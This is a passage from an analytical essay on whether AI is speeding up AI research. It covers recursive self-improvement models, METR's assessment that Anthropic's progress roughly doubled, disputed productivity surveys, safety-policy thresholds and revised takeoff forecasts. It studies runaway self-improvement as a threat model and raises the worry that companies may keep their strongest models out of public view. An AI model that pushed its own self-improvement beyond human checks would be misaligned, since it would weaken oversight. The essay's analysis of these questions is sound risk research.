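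This is good evidence that full automation has not arrived, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a runaway does not require full automation. Under the definition Cunningham and colleagues use, the number of human researchers only has to stay constant. If each new model raises the same researchers' productivity enough, progress can accelerate while people still check every result. Flat success rates are also hard to interpret, because researchers may give better models harder tasks of the same length.

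Noahpinion's November essay summarises two further objections from Naam: diminishing returns will make each step in capability require exponentially more compute and money, and AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. The model already includes diminishing returns, so the first objection depends on whether they are steep enough to bring r, or the loop as a whole, below 1. The second objection is stronger, though the ECI would show little sign of a loop that had strengthened only in the previous few months.

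METR's November report on Anthropic, which drew on the company's internal data, has persuaded some forecasters that progress has sped up. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier and that Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Thezvi thinks there is a substantial chance, though under 50%, that AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027. He also worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

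### Garicano and Imas on the rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion similar to Naam's. According to Noahpinion, they show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

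Runaway progress is less likely if ideas get harder to find, but how much less depends on how quickly the research needed for each advance grows. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, progress by fully automated researchers keeps accelerating, but if it takes four times as much, progress slows down.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of research. If companies bid up the salaries of a few hundred experts, progress becomes more expensive even if the research is no harder. Separating rising prices from harder research would require a price index for AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing index fits, because compute gets rapidly cheaper while wages do not. The historical figures also come from a period when companies had to hire people to do most of the work. Once AI can do that work, the price of research labour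 could fall steeply.

Patel's related reply in favor of the fast view is that automated engineers would build tens of thousands of times as many reinforcement learning environments as people have now. If he is right, the initial speed-up could be very large. But this would not raise r, since a huge research effort could also use up the easy discoveries sooner. The speed-up would become self-reinforcing only if returns held up throughout that effort.

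### Fast progress on only part of the problem

The simple model treats AI software as one thing that improves evenly. In practice, AI is likely to help most with work that software can check quickly, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing new kinds of networks. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could cause a growth spurt that looks like the start of a runaway and then stalls. They consider a system whose total cost is the sum of two processes:

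1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and AI improves only A₂, the efficiency of the second process. Suppose each process initially uses 50 units of compute. If AI makes the second one 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency has roughly doubled, and even infinite progress on the second process would add only another 1%. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of working time. During such a spurt, a company would see its progress accelerate and might not know that the easy gains were about to run out.

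In the small-model training contest that METR studied, AI agents also stopped finding easy gains sooner than people did. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more agents, or running them for longer, currently adds little to the loop. The result comes from one task, and better models may make more progress before they level off.

AI may also get better at AI research without improving as much at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence across all domains. Automated researchers need a score to optimise, so a model could become superb at coding, mathematics and its developers' benchmarks while improving slowly at work with no clear score, such as running an organisation. Runaway improvement limited to the scored skills would not produce AGI as it is usually defined.

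Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they describe how the first could lead to the second. A narrow research system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples or continues to learn after training. Critics of language models count both abilities among the missing components, so such a discovery could extend the acceleration to many other kinds of work.

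### Why acceleration could look like a step from outside

Automated research changes the rate of progress, so by itself it can produce a change of slope or a runaway, but not a step. Suppose a company automates its research overnight and its rate of progress rises from 15 ECI points a year to 75. Its best model is no more capable the next morning. Over the following months, the company's best score rises by about 6 points a month, and its staff can observe the gains as they happen.

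The company's customers, however, would see a sudden rise. If the company releases its next model after six months, the score will be 37.5 points higher than the last model's, instead of the 7.5 expected from the old trend. The extra 30 points equal two years of progress at the old rate, so anyone who applied AI Impacts' method to the released models would record a large step. Only later releases would show whether the rise came from a true step, a steeper slope or a runaway.

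A company in this position might also wait longer between releases. Chips that serve customers can't run experiments or automated researchers, and as those researchers become more productive, the company gives up more research for each chip it uses to serve customers. Some companies might therefore keep their best models for internal use, which would widen the gap between the models they have and the ones the public has seen just as progress speeds up.

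The automation of AI research is unlikely to be sudden. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay on the site Hyperdimensional, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, as AI takes on more of the work. That would be an extraordinary change, but a company would have many months to notice that its research was speeding up.

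Automated researchers, like human researchers, could still cause a sudden jump in capability by finding a new method that exploits an overhang of computing power. Automation would make such discoveries more frequent, and if they became frequent enough, the jumps would merge into faster, continuous progress.

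## Acceleration measured inside the companies in 2026

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the companies will know first, because they can use their strongest models before releasing them and only they know how many people and chips went into each one. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026), outside researchers used Anthropic's internal records to estimate how fast its models were improving, and concluded that the pace had probably doubled in about a year.

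### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR assessed whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any change came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

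Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, measures of how efficiently its methods used compute and data, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. The interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide relevant information.

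Anthropic could also remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

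The public has METR's verdict and a handful of figures, but little of the reasoning. One reason to take the verdict seriously is that METR's team had not expected it. They thought a marked acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast, because research gets harder as it advances and progress depends heavily on growing compute. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the team still disagreed about how to interpret the data.

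thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. Some of it may, but the redactions also cover evidence for other explanations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, quotes an Anthropic researcher from METR's report whose "favored interpretation" is a factor other than AI. Anthropic redacted the name of the factor.

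### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Its main measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On METR's chart, dprkay reads the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

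The simplest way to estimate such a change is to fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date:

score(t) = a + b₁ · t + (b₂ − b₁) · max(0, t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the date of the bend (October 2025), b₁ is the slope before it, b₂ is the slope after it, and a sets the starting level. The acceleration is b₂ / b₁. Each slope rests on only a few models, so the luck of one model can tilt a line noticeably. For a single line, the standard error of the slope is

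standard error = s / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of a score from the line, tᵢ are the models' dates and t̄ is their average. Suppose a company finishes eight models at even intervals over a year, and each lands about 2 points off the line. The standard error is 2.2 points a year, so a measured slope of 29 could easily be 25 or 33. With only four models, the range would widen to about 24 to 34.

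The earlier slope is also uncertain, and dividing by it makes the range around the ratio lopsided. If the old rate was between 12 and 18 points a year, a new rate of 29 is between 1.6 and 2.4 times as fast. METR's interval also extends further above 1.9 than below it.

That interval accounts for chance under only one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the central estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly anything had changed, to 2.9. Overall, METR would therefore not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

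Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate the progress it was making, which would make its recent pace look faster by comparison. If the recent slope is 29 points a year, the earlier one would have to be about 21 instead of 15 to bring the ratio down to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing their scores may hide some of its improvement. The lower figure happens to be close to the statistically insignificant 30% rise that Google DeepMind found on its own index.

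### A step at Mythos or a steeper slope

Anthropic's public models alone could also reflect one large jump followed by progress at the old rate, since Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, scored far above the models before it. The distinction matters because a single large model can explain a jump but not a lasting increase in the rate of progress, which needs a lasting cause.

The two readings give the same estimate of Mythos Preview's capability and differ mainly in their forecasts for later models. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year. In one case, the slope rises to 29 points a year in October 2025. In the other, it stays at 15, but a one-time jump six months later brings the score to the same level. The table shows the gain since October 2025.

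| Months since October 2025 | Change of slope | One step, old slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 6 | 14.5 points | 14.5 points |
| 9 | 22 points | 18 points |
| 12 | 29 points | 22 points |

Because the noise is 2 points, a single model in the ninth month would hardly be enough to distinguish the readings. By the twelfth month, they differ by 7 points, so even a few models should be enough.

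Anthropic's unreleased models date from these months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the code names METR received: Model 2 (which finished training in July), Model 3 (August and September) and Model 4 (September and October). Anthropic had given an estimate of roughly 1.7 in a system card, its published account of a model's tests. The estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added the recent internal models. If Mythos had been a one-time jump, adding later models should have lowered the estimate towards 1.

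They do not rule out a step combined with a change of slope. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a step at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data quite well. This seems plausible because Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's Opus line, and moving to larger models may well bring a one-off gain. A step would leave less acceleration to attribute to AI.

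The mixture of model sizes also complicates the slope. On dprkay's chart, recent Opus models without Mythos rose by 34.8 points a year, and Mythos models by 27 to 29. The smaller Opus models cannot keep gaining at that rate for long without overtaking the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may have trained the Opus models on output from Mythos (distillation), which would let them catch up quickly, after which they would slow to the pace of the Mythos models.

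The public's view of progress can lag behind the companies' own, as it did with these unreleased models. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* identifies Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, as a variant of Model 3. At 29 points a year, a two-month delay amounts to about 5 points, so customers who try the new model see all at once an improvement that Anthropic's staff had already been using. METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the released version.

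However, the hidden lead on the index is modest. Model 2 and the early Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which dprkay equates to three weeks of progress. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, thinks companies also get more from the same model than ordinary users do because they run it with something like 10,000 times as much compute, an advantage the scores do not measure.

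### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this substantially uncertain. Taken literally, this estimate implies that AI has less than doubled the pace. If Anthropic now moves at 1.9 times its old pace, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the true acceleration is 1.4-fold, AI's contribution is about 1.3-fold.

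The estimate depends partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce the acceleration, but hiring, better data and new training methods, among other things, remain possible causes. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring: one called it the biggest factor, and the other placed it among the top two. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

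nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that was still active after METR's report, makes the best sceptical argument. The industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled and then stayed fairly straight. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount. The industry as a whole hasn't sped up twice, and nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier acceleration to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

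METR's finding about training compute does not fully answer this, because a company could get much more out of reinforcement learning by improving its training problems and graders, or by moving compute between training stages, even if its total compute kept growing at the old rate. METR had figures for the compute in each domain and may have checked for this, but readers can't see that analysis. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

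Later scores should help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic was catching up, its slope should stay near its new level, as OpenAI's did. If AI is speeding up its own development, the slope should keep rising, and other companies with comparable agents should speed up too. Public evidence on other companies so far supports nostalgebraist, since OpenAI's Astra was only about three weeks ahead of the existing trend in September. On Anthropic's own slope, METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased again. dprkay suspects that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one.

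### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If the figure were right, it would matter a great deal because, in the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues, a self-sustaining acceleration requires roughly a twelvefold gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points.

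The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. People who get a lot out of AI may be more likely to answer. Respondents also have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, which people do badly. In an experiment that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but people's estimates could still be wrong by a similar amount.

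An average can also hide how different the answers are. If nine people report a fourfold gain and one reports an 84-fold gain, the average is 12-fold. An earlier system card showed this kind of skew. *wunan's Shortform* records that heavy users at Anthropic reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold.

Even an accurate survey answer may cover only part of the job. Someone who does half of their work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed finishes everything about 1.8 times as fast. That would reconcile the survey with METR's benchmark estimate, even without counting the time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

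In May, METR (2026) made similar criticisms of a survey that pointed the other way. Anthropic had used this staff survey in a risk report to help show that the danger from automated research was very low. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the survey was weak evidence for it. The new survey, which points to rapid acceleration, has the same weaknesses. METR treats its answers as consistent with a doubling but hard to interpret, which is about right.

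### Anthropic's own measurements

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully hand over up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). A year later, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic had put the share above 80% in May.

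The share of code Claude writes is a poor guide to how much faster engineers work. If engineers used to spend a fifth of their time typing code, and Claude now does 80% of that, they save 16% of their time and can do about 1.2 times as much work. The gain could be much larger if easier coding lets them run experiments they would never have attempted, but the share of code does not measure that.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September, addresses the question more directly. It estimates the share of research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, so both figures could be wrong if the models misjudge work done by Claude.

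The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed curve. If the share was exactly 1% in February, a straight line through the two values reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-curve through the same values reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% around the end of January 2027. Neither curve accounts for the last tasks being harder than the rest, and people still check the work that Claude leads.

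In the same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. In August, it had written that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with a private version of the August report that METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

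The wording matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as an early warning in its safety policy. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, goes further and says that, from her reading of the new assessment and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

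Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. Benzinga describes Anthropic's question as how much faster the work is going than it would without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 is the company's pace relative to its own pace before October 2025, and only about 80% of that increase is due to AI, so AI's effect is about 1.6-fold, safely below 2. But AI was already helping a little before then. If it was making progress 20% faster, its total effect is now about 1.9-fold, and nobody can measure this precisely enough to tell 1.9 from 2.

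ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" in its August report, but with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once models pass every test of whether they can do the work, the company has to judge instead how much they speed it up, which it does using surveys, a few trends and opinion.

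In its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. thezvi objects that Anthropic could not say this with confidence a few days after METR's report. Mythos 5.2 is somewhat weaker than Model 4, the strongest of the internal models METR studied, but thezvi considers the two reasonably close. McCandlish wrote in his reply to METR that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress and where Anthropic stands against its policy.

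### OpenAI's research tasks and its rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI has published more about how AI performs on its researchers' actual tasks. Naam uses the data to argue that the popular charts exaggerate AI progress. If METR's time horizons are doubling every four months, the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time should have doubled between June and October. It grew far more slowly in OpenAI's internal data, and Naam finds that the gap between forecasts and performance on real work is widening. He attributes much of the gap to the fact that tasks a program can grade are tidier than real work.

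Naam's evidence and METR's come from different companies, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not released data of the same quality. Naam also measures how much work AI completes without help, while METR heard at Anthropic that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people. A researcher who hands over fifty short tasks a day and corrects the ones that fail could work much faster even if the tasks stayed the same length. Naam's data are therefore better evidence against autonomous AI researchers arriving early than against research speeding up.

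OpenAI's spending is consistent with this heavy use of AI assistance. By dprkay's reading of the company's published chart, AI use at the 90th percentile of its researchers doubled between July 10 and August 15, to $7,500 a day. At customer prices, that would be about $1.9 million for such a researcher over a year of 250 working days, though the cost to OpenAI may be a tenth of that. dprkay still thinks OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings, so growth in AI use will soon have to come from cheaper models instead of higher spending.

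On November 17, OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model High for AI self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires either a superhuman research agent or a pace at which OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

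High therefore describes how much AI helps researchers, and doesn't by itself imply any particular rate of progress. One good assistant for each researcher might double the company's research labour while its supply of chips stayed the same. Research effort would then rise about 1.4-fold, if labour and chips matter equally and one can partly replace the other. AI assistants can also work in parallel and overnight, so the real effect could be larger. But OpenAI could reach High with a smaller speed-up than the one METR estimates at Anthropic, and well short of the fivefold pace that would count as Critical.

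### Changed forecasts

Many forecasters had expected less acceleration in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had predicted that AI would speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano revised their forecasts towards faster progress. Christiano's new view is about how soon and how fast AI will advance, and it is compatible with his earlier argument that slightly worse versions of a technology come first.

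thezvi describes the measured pace as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff, and writes that naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He does not treat this as certain, and lists bottlenecks and errors in the estimates among the things that could prove it wrong. METR's own finding of no serious bottleneck covers only the next 12 months. Its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it isn't confident in the current one.

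These revisions add little independent evidence for a runaway, because Cotra, the AI Futures Project, Christiano and thezvi were all responding at least partly to the same assessment, which rests on one company's data. METR's later update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models, so it can't confirm what the unreleased ones contributed. Readers who expected no acceleration until AI could do research alone still have good reason to change their minds, but those who already expected AI assistance to bring a gradual speed-up have learned mainly that it may have arrived somewhat early.
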